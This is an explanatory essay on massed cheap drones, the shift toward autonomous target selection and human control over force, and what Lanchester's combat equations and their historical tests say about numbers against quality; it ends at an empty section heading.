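# Massed autonomous drones and human control over the use of force

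## What is autonomous cheap mass?

Cheap mass is the use of low-cost uncrewed weapons, mostly drones, in large numbers. It becomes autonomous when the weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Russia and Ukraine now build millions of drones, and in 2026 Iran and the United States attacked each other with long-range drones that each cost about as much as a car. People still choose the targets for most of these weapons. Whether this will continue is disputed, because factories may produce drones faster than armed forces can find people to steer or watch them, and software that picks targets could reduce the need for those people.

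### Why advanced forces came to buy few weapons

The Allies won the Second World War in large part by outproducing their enemies, even though many German tanks and aircraft were individually better. According to Paul Scharre's *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015), by 1944 the Allies were making more than 51,000 tanks and 167,000 aircraft a year. Germany made 17,800 tanks, and the Axis countries together made just under 68,000 aircraft.

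Numbers mattered so much partly because weapons often missed. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) reports that fewer than one bomb in five fell within 1,000 feet of its target in that war. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says that knocking out one factory took a dozen bombers with dozens of bombs each, while decades later one aircraft could fire one weapon at a particular window. Once a single weapon nearly always hits, it makes sense to spend a great deal on the aircraft that carries it.

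The United States made that choice in the 1970s, when Soviet conventional forces outnumbered NATO's by about three to one. It developed stealth aircraft, better sensors and guided weapons, a programme that strategists call the second offset. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army with fewer than 200 American deaths. Few countries could copy the method because, as Horowitz and Schwartz explain, it required satellites and surveillance aircraft to find the target, bombers or submarines to carry the weapon, and trained people to make the parts work together.

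As ships and aircraft became more expensive, the Pentagon bought fewer and required each one to do more jobs, which raised the cost again and shrank the force. *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance* (Scharre, 2014), an article in The National Interest, reports that from 2001 to 2008 the peacetime budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation, while the number of combat ships fell by 10 percent and the number of combat aircraft by nearly 20 percent. Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, had joked in 1984 that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the services would have to share. The F-22 fighter partly fits his prediction. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) recounts that the Air Force planned for 750 F-22s but fielded 187, and has no way to buy more.

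### What made accuracy cheap

Precision guidance is about fifty years old, but many more buyers can now afford it. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026), Horowitz and Kahn name three inputs that anyone can now obtain: commercial manufacturing, easy access to precision guidance, and advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy. Satellite navigation can guide a cheap airframe to a point on a map. The consumer drone market had already driven down the price of parts and given factories experience making them in volume, so wartime buyers in Russia and Ukraine could draw on an industry that hobbyists had funded.

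The Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes, is the standard example. It costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and has a range of up to 2,000 kilometres. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, as much as 40 to 100 Shaheds. The Shahed is slow, carries a much smaller warhead and is fairly easy to shoot down. Horowitz and Kahn say that defenders can often stop up to 80 percent of a barrage. Even at that rate of loss, the attacker spends only $100,000 to $250,000 for each drone that gets through.

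Production figures show the same gap. Russia has advertised a goal of building up to 1,000 Geran-2s, its own version of the drone, a day. In all of 2025, Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors, which are among the missiles that shoot such drones down. Ukraine could build four million drones a year by late 2024, most of them small.

### From Scharre's swarm to precise mass

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, made an early and influential case for using military robots in large numbers while at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2014) released his report *The Coming Swarm* that October. In an article for The National Interest, he drew on a 2008 simulation of an air war over Taiwan by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND's analysts assumed that every missile from an American F-22 destroyed a Chinese fighter and that every Chinese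 missile missed the F-22s. The United States still lost, because the F-22s ran out of missiles and the surviving Chinese fighters attacked the tankers and command aircraft. The assumptions were deliberately extreme, and the result reflects missile stocks and vulnerable support aircraft as much as fighters, but it shows how a force that is better in every duel can still lose the battle. Scharre proposed dividing the work of one expensive aircraft among many cheap uncrewed ones, so that the group would be superior even if the individual aircraft were not.

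Such machines have to be *attritable*, a Pentagon word for something cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst, distinguishes attritable systems, which are designed for reuse but which a commander can risk, from expendable ones, such as the cardboard drones that Ukraine used against a Russian airbase in 2023. A machine can become attritable over time. The United States once guarded its MQ-9 Reaper drones closely because it had few of them. It now has many and plans to retire them, and Benitez observes that it accepts losses over Yemen and Iran. The Pentagon calls weapons at the other end of the scale *exquisite*, meaning that they are costly, slow to build and painful to lose.

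The phrase *affordable mass* was first used about munitions. In *Affordable Mass*, a policy paper for the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, Mark Gunzinger (2021) argued that the Air Force needed guided weapons cheap enough to strike 100,000 or more aimpoints in a long war. In 2023 the Air Force applied the phrase to lower-cost, semi-autonomous aircraft that would accompany crewed fighters. The same year the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems that are attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose. There is still no official definition of affordable mass. Benitez, who discloses that he runs a drone company, proposes that a force has it when it can replace its losses as fast as it is likely to take them. The B-24 heavy bomber met that standard in 1944, when a single American plant built about 650 each month and the Army Air Forces lost between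 100 and 250 heavy bombers of all types. A cheap drone might not meet it if its supply chain is too fragile to keep up with losses.

*Precise mass* is Horowitz's term, which he was using by 2024, for precise weapons and sensors cheap enough for states, and some militant groups, to use in large numbers. It emphasises accuracy. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made the phrase known well beyond specialists. The first wave of American attacks included LUCAS, a drone that the United States had reverse-engineered from the Shahed, and Iran responded by firing thousands of one-way attack drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. Zakaria called precise mass "the right phrase" in a newspaper column, *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, and Horowitz was still explaining it in October to Plenzler (2026), in *How Far Behind is the US when it comes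 to Drone Warfare*. Horowitz is not a neutral observer, since he pushed for the creation of LUCAS while at the Pentagon, according to TWZ, a defence news site. The Pentagon has requested $54 billion to expand autonomous drone warfare.

### Numbers, coordination and the choice of target

Drones can be used in large numbers, coordinate with each other, or choose what to attack. Any one of these can occur without the others, but writers on drones often conflate them.

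*Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) distinguishes a swarm from a "deluge". The members of a swarm adjust their movements to one another, as ants or wolves do, whereas a thousand drones flying independently are only a mass. Coordination need not involve any decision to attack. For example, the small boats that the US Office of Naval Research used to demonstrate swarming in 2014 practised escorting a ship.

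The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition has hardly changed since 2012. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and attack targets without the operator's input (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A drone that only steers itself, or that accurately hits a target someone chose for it, does not meet the definition because it does not select its own targets.

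Both armies in Ukraine use remotely piloted quadcopters along the front, which may cost a few hundred dollars each. A pilot in video goggles sees through the drone's camera, finds a vehicle or a soldier and flies the drone into it. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in Asia Times in April 2026, stress that this requires a skilled operator and an unbroken data link, which the enemy can jam. To avoid jamming, some pilots now control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, which limits its range to about 20 kilometres. Thousands of these drones are cheap mass, but they are neither a swarm nor autonomous weapons, and each attack occupies a trained person from start to finish.

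A Shahed sent to fixed coordinates needs no pilot in flight. Someone chooses the building or radar site before launch, and the drone navigates there and explodes. It is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because it does not select its target, although newspapers often call it one. A state can therefore launch hundreds of these drones in a night without hundreds of pilots and without letting a machine choose any targets, provided the targets do not move.

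A loitering weapon that searches for a class of target is one way to attack targets that move. The people who launch it specify a type of object, such as a missile launcher, and an area to search. The weapon flies around until its sensors register a match, then attacks. Because the software chooses the individual object, this is an autonomous weapon even if the army owns only one. LUCAS may be such a weapon. Defense One's commentary *The Pentagon moves into the era of affordable mass* (2026) credits it with visual recognition that lets it find and hit specific military hardware. That could mean that LUCAS searches an area for any launcher, which would fit the definition, or only that it makes a final check on an object a planner had already picked, which would not. In the Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran*, Horowitz says such drones tend for now to be remotely piloted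 or "fire-and-forget". There are signs that this is changing. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that an experimental Russian drone was under AI guidance alone when it killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July.

People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is *in* the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, *on* the loop if the person can stop attacks under way, and *out* of the loop if neither holds. The quadcopter pilot is clearly in the loop. Whoever approved the Shahed's coordinates is also in the loop in a looser sense, though nobody may be able to call the drone back. The searching weapon's operator is on the loop if there is a working link and enough time to use it, and out of it otherwise. Horowitz says that when senior American officials promise a human in the loop, they mean that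 some person will be responsible for the use of force, not that anyone will watch each weapon until impact.

### The argument in four links

The worry that cheap drones will push people out of these decisions goes back to the early case for building them. Scharre wrote in 2015 that to control each of a large number of robots remotely would take too many people and slow operations down, so the robots would have to cooperate autonomously while humans commanded the mission as a whole. He counted this as an advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons can accept the same reasoning and draw the opposite moral. Spelled out, it runs:

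1. Numbers win. A large force of cheap drones can defeat or exhaust a smaller force of better weapons.
2. People cannot direct the numbers. No armed force can find enough pilots and supervisors for all the drones that it can build.
3. So machines decide. Commanders let software select and attack targets.
4. So human control weakens, and escalation becomes likelier.

Each link in the argument can fail separately. Greater numbers may not win. Under Lanchester's equations, the classic mathematics of attrition, they are a large advantage in some conditions and a much smaller one in others. Even Horowitz and Schwartz expect submarines and stealthy aircraft to survive, since drones cannot hit targets that nobody has located. A shortage of people may not be a constraint, as the Shahed shows for fixed targets. Where it is, software can do the flying and searching and still leave the attack to a person.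 Scharre himself imagined small aircraft that would search roads for mobile missiles and send the coordinates to human controllers. A machine that does select its targets may still be under considerable control if the people who launch it restrict where, when and against what it can act, though how much restriction is enough for *meaningful human control* is disputed. Escalation is a separate question, because a weapon can escape its operators' control without the war spreading.

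Machines may also come to make decisions for reasons that have little to do with the number of drones. Jamming cuts the link between a pilot and a drone, and Horowitz thinks this alone makes more autonomy close to inevitable in a war between major powers. The same pressure would apply to an army with only ten drones and a pilot for each.

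## What do Lanchester's equations say about numbers against quality?

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who worked on cars and aeroplanes, put the claim that numbers win into its standard mathematical form. He published the idea in October 1914 in a series of articles for *Engineering*, later reprinted as *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). A few months before the war, he had predicted that the great powers would one day use thousands of aircraft, possibly tens of thousands.

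Lanchester wanted to explain why commanders try to concentrate their forces, and he concluded that the benefit depends on the weapons used. A swordsman fights one enemy at a time, so 1,000 swordsmen gain little by catching 500 equally skilled enemies alone. The extra men can only stand behind the fighting line, and the larger force loses about 500 men in killing 500. Riflemen, however, can all shoot at the same few enemies. By Lanchester's calculation, 1,000 riflemen who catch 500 of the enemy alone will kill them all and lose only 134 men. They can then destroy another 500, for a total loss of 293.

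### The square law

Suppose that N cheap aircraft fight M better ones, and that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. On average, one cheap aircraft destroys better ones at a rate a, and one better aircraft destroys cheap ones at a rate b. The losses on each side then depend on how many enemies are firing:

dM/dt = −aN

dN/dt = −bM

Here dM/dt is the rate at which M changes, and the minus sign shows that M is falling. The *quality ratio* is q = b/a. If q is 9, one better aircraft destroys cheap ones nine times as fast as one cheap aircraft destroys better ones.

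We can find the winner without knowing how long the battle lasts. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dN/dM = bM/aN = qM/N

This rearranges to N dN = qM dM. Integrating both sides gives Lanchester's square law:

N² − qM² = constant

If N² is larger than qM² at the start, it stays larger throughout, so M reaches zero first and the cheap side wins with √(N² − qM²) aircraft left. If qM² is larger, the better side wins with √(M² − N²/q) left. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls N² and qM² the sides' fighting strengths. In his example, one force has twice as many units as its enemy, but each enemy unit is three times as effective. The larger force wins because two squared is four, which is more than the enemy's advantage of three.

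Under the square law, numbers matter more than rate of fire because an extra aircraft both adds firepower and gives the enemy one more target, so every other aircraft on its side lasts a little longer. A higher rate of fire only adds firepower. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen in the same time. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 such gunners, rather than the 63 or so that their firepower alone would suggest. The enemy concentrates on 250 men the fire that 1,000 would have shared, so each gunner survives only a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does four times as much damage in total.

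Under the square law, one unit of quality q is worth √q cheap ones. MacKay describes a way of teaching the model in which planners first convert everything into a common unit, for example by counting each of 20 tanks as 30 soldiers and adding the resulting 600 to 1,000 troops, and then put the total into the equations. He points out that this cannot be correct because it turns quality into quantity before the calculation starts, and the difference between the two is the main point of the model.

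### The linear law

Swordsmen follow a different rule. Say that D duels are under way at any moment, whatever the number of men waiting behind. The better side then loses men at the rate aD and the cheap side at the rate bD. Dividing one by the other gives

dN/dM = b/a = q

and therefore

N − qM = constant

Under Lanchester's linear law, doubling the size of a force only doubles its strength, and a unit q times as effective is worth q cheap ones, instead of √q as under the square law.

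Artillery that fires into an area without seeing its targets leads to the same result by another route. A shell is more likely to hit something when the area is full of enemies, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as on the number of guns. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) writes the equations for such unaimed fire with both numbers in each line. In the notation used here, they are

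dM/dt = −aNM

dN/dt = −bMN

Dividing one side's loss rate by the other's cancels the product of M and N, which again leaves dN/dM = q. An extra unit still adds firepower, but it no longer draws fire away from its neighbours, because the shells that land near them would have landed there anyway. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) accordingly applies the square law to direct fire and two separate linear laws to hand weapons and modern indirect fire.

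Spreading out helps against unaimed fire. MacKay shows that if a force occupies twice the area with the same number of units, each enemy gun does half the damage. Cheap drones scattered over a wide area and a few expensive launchers hidden in a forest could both gain from this, as long as the enemy cannot see where they are.

Which law applies therefore depends on who can see and reach whom. Lanchester acknowledged this in his own example of a machine-gunner. When the enemy is searching a ridge at long range or firing volleys at a position, they cannot concentrate their fire on the gunner in particular, and his value rises from four riflemen towards sixteen.

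### Three hundred against 950

Burdette and colleagues (2026) applied the square law to AI and robotic aircraft in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published by the RAND Corporation in January 2026. They examined quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mass. They called their work a preliminary assessment, meant to set the terms for a more systematic debate, and said that researchers are still at an early stage in understanding how AI will change war.

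ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a news article about the report, is less cautious. It describes 300 of the best autonomous fighters ever built, able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, meeting 950 cheaper drones. The article says the drones win "every time" and presents this as the report's central finding.

The square law does give that winner if the quality ratio is nine. The better side's strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap side's is 950², or 902,500. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, so the cheap side destroys all 300 better aircraft and has about 304 of its own left.

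Under the square law, the better side kills nine for each one it loses only when the two sides have equal numbers, because the ratio of losses at any moment is qM/N. With 300 aircraft against 950, the better side begins by destroying about 2.8 cheap aircraft for each one it loses, and the ratio gets worse as the better side shrinks. Over the whole battle, the cheap side loses 646 aircraft and the better side loses 300, or about 2.2 to one. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses is always q, so 300 of the better aircraft could destroy 2,700 cheap ones. Against 950, they would win with about 194 left.

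The margin is also thinner than 304 survivors might suggest. Nine hundred cheap aircraft would have been an exact match for the 300, with both sides fighting to extinction. So the last 50 aircraft make the difference between none left and about 304. A small improvement in the better aircraft has an equally large effect:

| Quality ratio | Winner under the square law | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
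| 9 | Cheap side | 304 |
| 10 | Cheap side | 50 |
| 11 | Better side | 89 |

It would therefore be a mistake to rely on a prediction that one side will "win every time", because nobody can know the quality ratio to within 20 percent before a war. The equations also describe only average outcomes. Lanchester warned that they do not hold strictly once few men are left on either side, which is when a close battle is decided.

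### Where the ratio of nine comes from

The figure of nine to one comes from the air war over Germany in 1945. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND researchers rated the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, as roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. The square root of nine is three, so three Mustangs for each jet would have been enough to cancel the advantage. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about as large an advantage as a side can get against a sophisticated opponent of similar standing.

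This quality ratio is hard to get from war records. A historian can count how many Mustangs and jets each side shot down, but the ratio of losses already includes the effect of numbers. Under the square law, q is the ratio of losses multiplied by N/M. For example, if jets had shot down three Mustangs for each jet lost while facing three times their own number, q would be nine. The same three-to-one record in even fights would make q only three. Under the linear law, q would be three in both cases.

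Nine may also be too low a ceiling. The coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 with very small losses, and its advantage in quality over many Iraqi units was presumably far greater than that of a jet over a Mustang. RAND's suggestion is consistent with this example only because it is limited to sophisticated peers, and Iraq was not one. That limit is reasonable for a war between the United States and China, but it means we cannot apply the figure to every war in which one side has better weapons. We also cannot infer much from two piloted aircraft of 1945 about a stealthy fighter that a cheap drone might be unable to find. If the drones can never hit the better aircraft, a is zero, q is infinite, and no number of drones will win the exchange of fire.

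A force with an infinite quality ratio can still lose for reasons the equations leave out. In RAND's simulated war over Taiwan, the F-22s lost because they ran out of missiles. Lanchester assumed that every unit could keep firing until an enemy destroyed it. This overstates the strength of a smaller, better force, because each of its aircraft has to fire more shots than each aircraft in a larger one.

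Lanchester thought no single ratio could capture everything that makes one force better than another. He included the efficiency of weapons because he could get comparable figures for it. He wrote that training and morale could no more be put into an equation than the quality of wine could be judged by its weight. He still defended the mathematics because newspapers and general staffs were constantly comparing the sizes of armies. He thought it illogical to accept the arithmetic of counting soldiers but refuse to correct the count for how they fight.

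### What the same money buys

An armed force usually has a budget, so the number of aircraft it can buy depends on their price. If one better aircraft costs as much as c cheap ones, the budget that buys M better aircraft buys N = cM cheap ones. The two forces are then equal when q = c² under the square law, or when q = c under the linear law.

RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. With equal budgets, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as good to break even under the square law, but only 4.7 times as good under the linear law. A quality ratio of nine lies between the two, so the winner would depend on which law fits the fighting. For example, the price of 300 crewed fighters would buy 1,410 robotic ones. At that ratio, the robotic fighters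 would win under the square law with about 1,085 left, but lose under the linear law, with about 143 of the crewed fighters surviving.

The researchers expect robotic fighters to be cheaper because they need no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, all of which add weight and cost. Nobody has to fly them regularly to stay in practice, so an air force could store them for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. In the past, a side that used numbers to overcome better aircraft generally had to spend more in total. At RAND's price it could spend less, since the 950 robotic aircraft in the example would cost about as much as 202 crewed fighters, two-thirds of what the losing side spent on its 300.

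Other estimates of price are more favourable still to the cheap side. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, an analysis of fighter costs by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, arrives at about a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication, describe uncrewed systems whose prices are orders of magnitude below those of today's purpose-built military equipment. The gap between the two laws widens quickly as the price falls:

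| Cheap units for the price of one better unit | Break-even quality ratio, square law | Break-even quality ratio, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4.7 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The bottom row does not show that a hundred hobby drones can beat a fighter. A small quadcopter cannot catch a jet, so the jet's quality advantage is infinite and the drone's price does not matter. The calculation makes sense only when the cheaper weapon can do the same job, even if less well. Even the 4.7 and the nine are not strictly comparable, because the prices are for a Valkyrie-like aircraft and a J-20, while the quality ratio is for two aircraft of the Second World War. The figures therefore do not show how well a Valkyrie would do against a J-20.

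The purchase price is also only part of the cost. CSIS leaves out development and upkeep, and mentions an official US estimate of $1.58 trillion to sustain the F-35 fighter over its lifetime. Keeping robotic aircraft in storage might make them even cheaper by comparison. But if they need their own bases, data links and maintenance crews, a force several times larger could cost more to keep than its purchase price suggests.

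The same reasoning shows when an improvement to a cheap drone is worth its price. Suppose that a better sensor doubles the drone's price, so the budget buys half as many. Under the square law, half the numbers means a quarter of the strength, so the sensor is worth buying only if it makes each drone more than four times as effective. Under the linear law, it need only make each drone more than twice as effective. The RAND researchers warn the Pentagon against loading every robotic aircraft with the best available equipment, and the square law supports their advice more strongly than the linear law does. The square law supports it less strongly where a drone needs the extra equipment to find the enemy at all.

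### Bringing the numbers to bear

Under the square law, the side with cheaper, more numerous aircraft has an advantage only if they fight at the same time. Lanchester showed this with an army of 50,000 that meets two equally good armies of 40,000 and 30,000. If it fights them one after the other, the result is a draw, because the squares of 40,000 and 30,000 add up to the square of 50,000. If the two smaller armies join first, they have nearly twice the strength of the army of 50,000.

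The 950 drones face the same danger. If they arrive in two groups of 475, the 300 better aircraft destroy both and still have about 200 left. MacKay concludes that a force whose strength is in numbers should bring all its units into contact as quickly as possible, while a smaller and better force should try to fight its opponents one part at a time. Drones that wait on the ground for lack of operators are also out of the fight. The square law therefore gives commanders a reason to want drones that can fight together without a separate pilot for each.

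Sending every drone at once may still not be enough to win. MacKay considers a battle in which a few very effective units face a crowd of weaker ones. The better units have targets all around them, but the weaker ones cannot all attack so few enemies at the same time. He therefore makes the better side's losses depend on how many units it has left rather than on the number of attackers. In his equations, the better units kill fastest at the start and more slowly as targets become scarcer.

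If we apply MacKay's equations to the 300 and the 950, with q still at nine, the cheap side is down to about 229 aircraft by the time the better side has lost half its force. Even if every remaining aircraft can fight from then on, so that the square law applies in full, the better side wins with about 129 left. In other cases the better force wins the early fighting but loses in the end. MacKay argues that a technologically superior force with plenty of targets may be fighting under something closer to the linear law, even when everyone is aiming. This is a serious difficulty for the argument that numbers win, because it arises in the situation that advocates of mass have in mind.

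The side with better units can also increase its numbers. MacKay extends the square law to mixed forces, whose strength is their total number squared times the average quality of their units. By this rule, 300 fighters with a quality ratio of nine would need only 31 of the cheap drones beside them to overcome the 950. The added drones contribute little firepower and mainly draw fire that would otherwise hit the fighters, so 35 unarmed decoys would do almost as well. The calculation probably overstates the value of decoys, since it assumes that they are as hard to destroy as fighters and that the enemy cannot tell them apart. Still, it supports the Air Force's plan to fly cheaper aircraft alongside crewed fighters better than it supports replacing the fighters with cheaper aircraft.

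Decoys also affect which of the two laws applies. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers doubt that AI will make the battlefield transparent, because software cannot analyse information it does not have, and more computing power does not reliably solve the problem of combining data from many sensors in time. They expect AI to help the side that is hiding, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. If they are right, forces in a future war will fire more often at areas and guessed positions, which is the condition for the linear law. RAND's finding about hiding therefore weakens its finding about quantity, at least for a cheap force that has to search for a better-hidden one.

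Both laws are also hard to apply to drones that explode on their targets. Under the square law, the larger side pulls ahead because its survivors keep shooting, but a one-way drone can attack only once. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article for the US Army War College, calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small piloted drones. If only one drone in ten succeeds, that is still 13 successful attacks for the price of one missile. Doubling the spending would double the hits, not quadruple them. Davis argues that Lanchester's equations describe a continuous stream of fire, as from tanks or artillery, whereas drones arrive in waves that a defender can partly stop, and so require the salvo model that the American naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for missiles. He would keep Lanchester for the short period of an assault, after the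 attacker has suppressed the enemy's drones and can safely bring its troops together.

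## Do these equations describe real drone combat?

Drone warfare violates most of the conditions for Lanchester's square law, and researchers have struggled to find evidence for the law even in battles between infantry, tanks and piloted aircraft.

The conditions are easiest to see in an older version of the law. J. V. Chase, a US Navy lieutenant, derived it in 1902 to work out the results of war games between battleships, and the Navy kept his paper classified until 1972. According to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992), Chase assumed that every ship could fire at every enemy ship, and that gunners knew at once when a target was out of action and switched to another. He also assumed that each ship's fire stayed equally effective throughout, whatever the range or crew morale. Neither his equations nor Lanchester's basic ones have a term for reinforcements.

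Drones meet the condition of aimed fire well, since a pilot steers each quadcopter into a particular vehicle or soldier. They mostly fail the others. Small drones can fly about 30 kilometres, so on a front hundreds of kilometres long most of them cannot reach most of the enemy. A Shahed sent to fixed coordinates will fly on to a building that an earlier one has already destroyed. Effectiveness is not constant either. *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI that drew on fieldwork in Ukraine, found that any drone works less well as the enemy learns to counter it. To keep it useful, its owners have to update its software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Factories also send new drones to the front all the time.

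A model can still be useful when its assumptions are only roughly true, so it matters whether the square law predicts losses in practice.

### Tests against old battles

The square law and the linear law fit a single battle equally well when the only data are a starting and a final count for each side. Telling them apart requires daily figures for both armies, which are very rare.

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, reported the best-known success. He studied the American capture of Iwo Jima, a fortified Japanese island, in early 1945. About 54,000 Americans landed at the start, and another 19,000 joined them within six days, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel added a term P for the troops landing each day. If N is the number of Americans and M the number of Japanese, his equations in the notation used earlier are

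dN/dt = P − bM

dM/dt = −aN

He estimated b at 0.0544 and a at 0.0106. By these estimates, a Japanese soldier, often firing from a cave or bunker, put enemies out of action about 5.1 times as fast as an American did. Under the square law, an even match would have required about 2.3 Americans (the square root of 5.1) for each defender, or some 48,700 in all.

Engel judged by eye that his curve fitted the American figures. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022), a thesis by a US Navy officer, measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and about 0 for a formula that does no better than the average. Engel's curve scored 0.994, but many formulas that belong to neither the square law nor the linear law also scored above 0.99. The linear law scored 0.903, and the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, scored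 0.941. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (Samz, 1972) found that revised data on the battle also fitted Lanchester's equations closely.

These high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so Engel and Stymfal had to calculate the Japanese side from the equations they were testing. They also fitted the running total of American troops, which changes smoothly and is easier to match than each day's losses. When Stymfal calculated b separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although under the law it should be constant.

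Historians later compiled daily records of both sides in two larger battles. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used those from the Ardennes, the German offensive of December 1944 and January 1945 also known as the Battle of the Bulge. He combined each army's soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and artillery into one measure of strength, and then estimated the exponents s and t in a general formula:

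daily losses = constant × (enemy strength)^s × (own strength)^t

In the square law, s is 1 and t is 0; in the linear law, both are 1; and in the logarithmic law, s is 0 and t is 1. Bracken concluded that the linear law fitted all four versions of his model. In *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, Fricker (1998) extended the analysis to the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

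*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) added the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union at Kursk. None of the three laws fitted either battle well, and none consistently did better than the others. With suitable constants, all three gave about the same answer. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) gives the scores from that study and from one by Lucas and Dinges, who counted only the troops fighting at Kursk each day. The table shows them beside Stymfal's.

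| Data | R², square law | R², linear law | R², logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, running total of American troops | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Kursk, troops fighting each day | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, total numbers | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Ardennes, number of soldiers | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Lucas and Dinges got much better results, with R² around 0.8 for all three laws, by dividing Kursk into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. But they did equally well by predicting the average loss for each phase, so once they knew the phase, the number of soldiers in each army added almost nothing to the prediction.

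Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk, the Soviet share of the losses rose on days when the Soviets had a larger advantage in numbers, the opposite of what the square law predicts. Commanders may send more troops where they expect heavier losses, which would hide the benefit of numbers, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this can account for the whole pattern. They also found that for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were present. But the amount of ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet troops correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). The linear law for unaimed fire would predict this if one counted shots instead of soldiers. For drones, this suggests that analysts should count how many an army launches, because the number it owns may be a poor predictor of the damage it does.

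The Battle of Britain is a closer parallel to combat between drones because it was fought between aircraft. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) compared daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In its best fit, British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses rose with that number to the power 0.9. Doubling German sorties therefore multiplied British losses by about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9. Larger raids favoured the Germans somewhat, but the ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces, as the square law predicts it should.

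### Tactics and the quality ratio

Hughes thinks the square law describes land combat poorly because defenders use terrain and fortifications, and because much of the value of gunfire comes from forcing the enemy to keep down and stay put. An army can win this way without killing many people. He thinks the law suits warships better, since they have no trenches and usually win by putting other ships out of action.

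Epstein (1985), in *The Calculus of Conventional War*, proposed dropping Lanchester's equations, in which both sides stay and fight until one is gone. Epstein's alternative lets a defender give up ground to save soldiers when its losses exceed what its commander will accept, and lets the attacker decide how hard to press. The US National Academies observe that people who dismiss a model as Lanchesterian often mean, more broadly, that it treats war as a head-on fight to the finish and leaves out manoeuvre.

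Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, expects numbers and new technology to matter less than how well an army uses them, which he calls force employment. He argues that an army that uses cover, spreads out and suppresses the enemy's fire as it moves can survive weapons that would destroy it in the open. Davis disagrees with Biddle about drones but quotes his advice that students of the war in Ukraine should not expect it to bring "transformational change" to American strategy.

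Lanchester's equations can account for good tactics by changing the quality ratio, but this makes them much less useful for prediction. Hughes describes a study in which T. R. Beall could reproduce the results of historical sea battles with simple equations if he already knew which ships had fired, when, at which targets and how accurately. Without that knowledge, no model could have predicted the results, however detailed it was.

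Good evidence shows that tactics matter for drones too. Bronk and Watling report that results depend largely on crew skill, using several kinds of drone together, and planning flights with information about weather, radio interference and enemy air defences. Drones also work best alongside artillery and electronic warfare. Massed drones may inflict crippling losses on an unprepared army, but preparation can make them much less efficient. So the same number of drones could decide one battle and have little effect on another.

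### Hughes's salvo model

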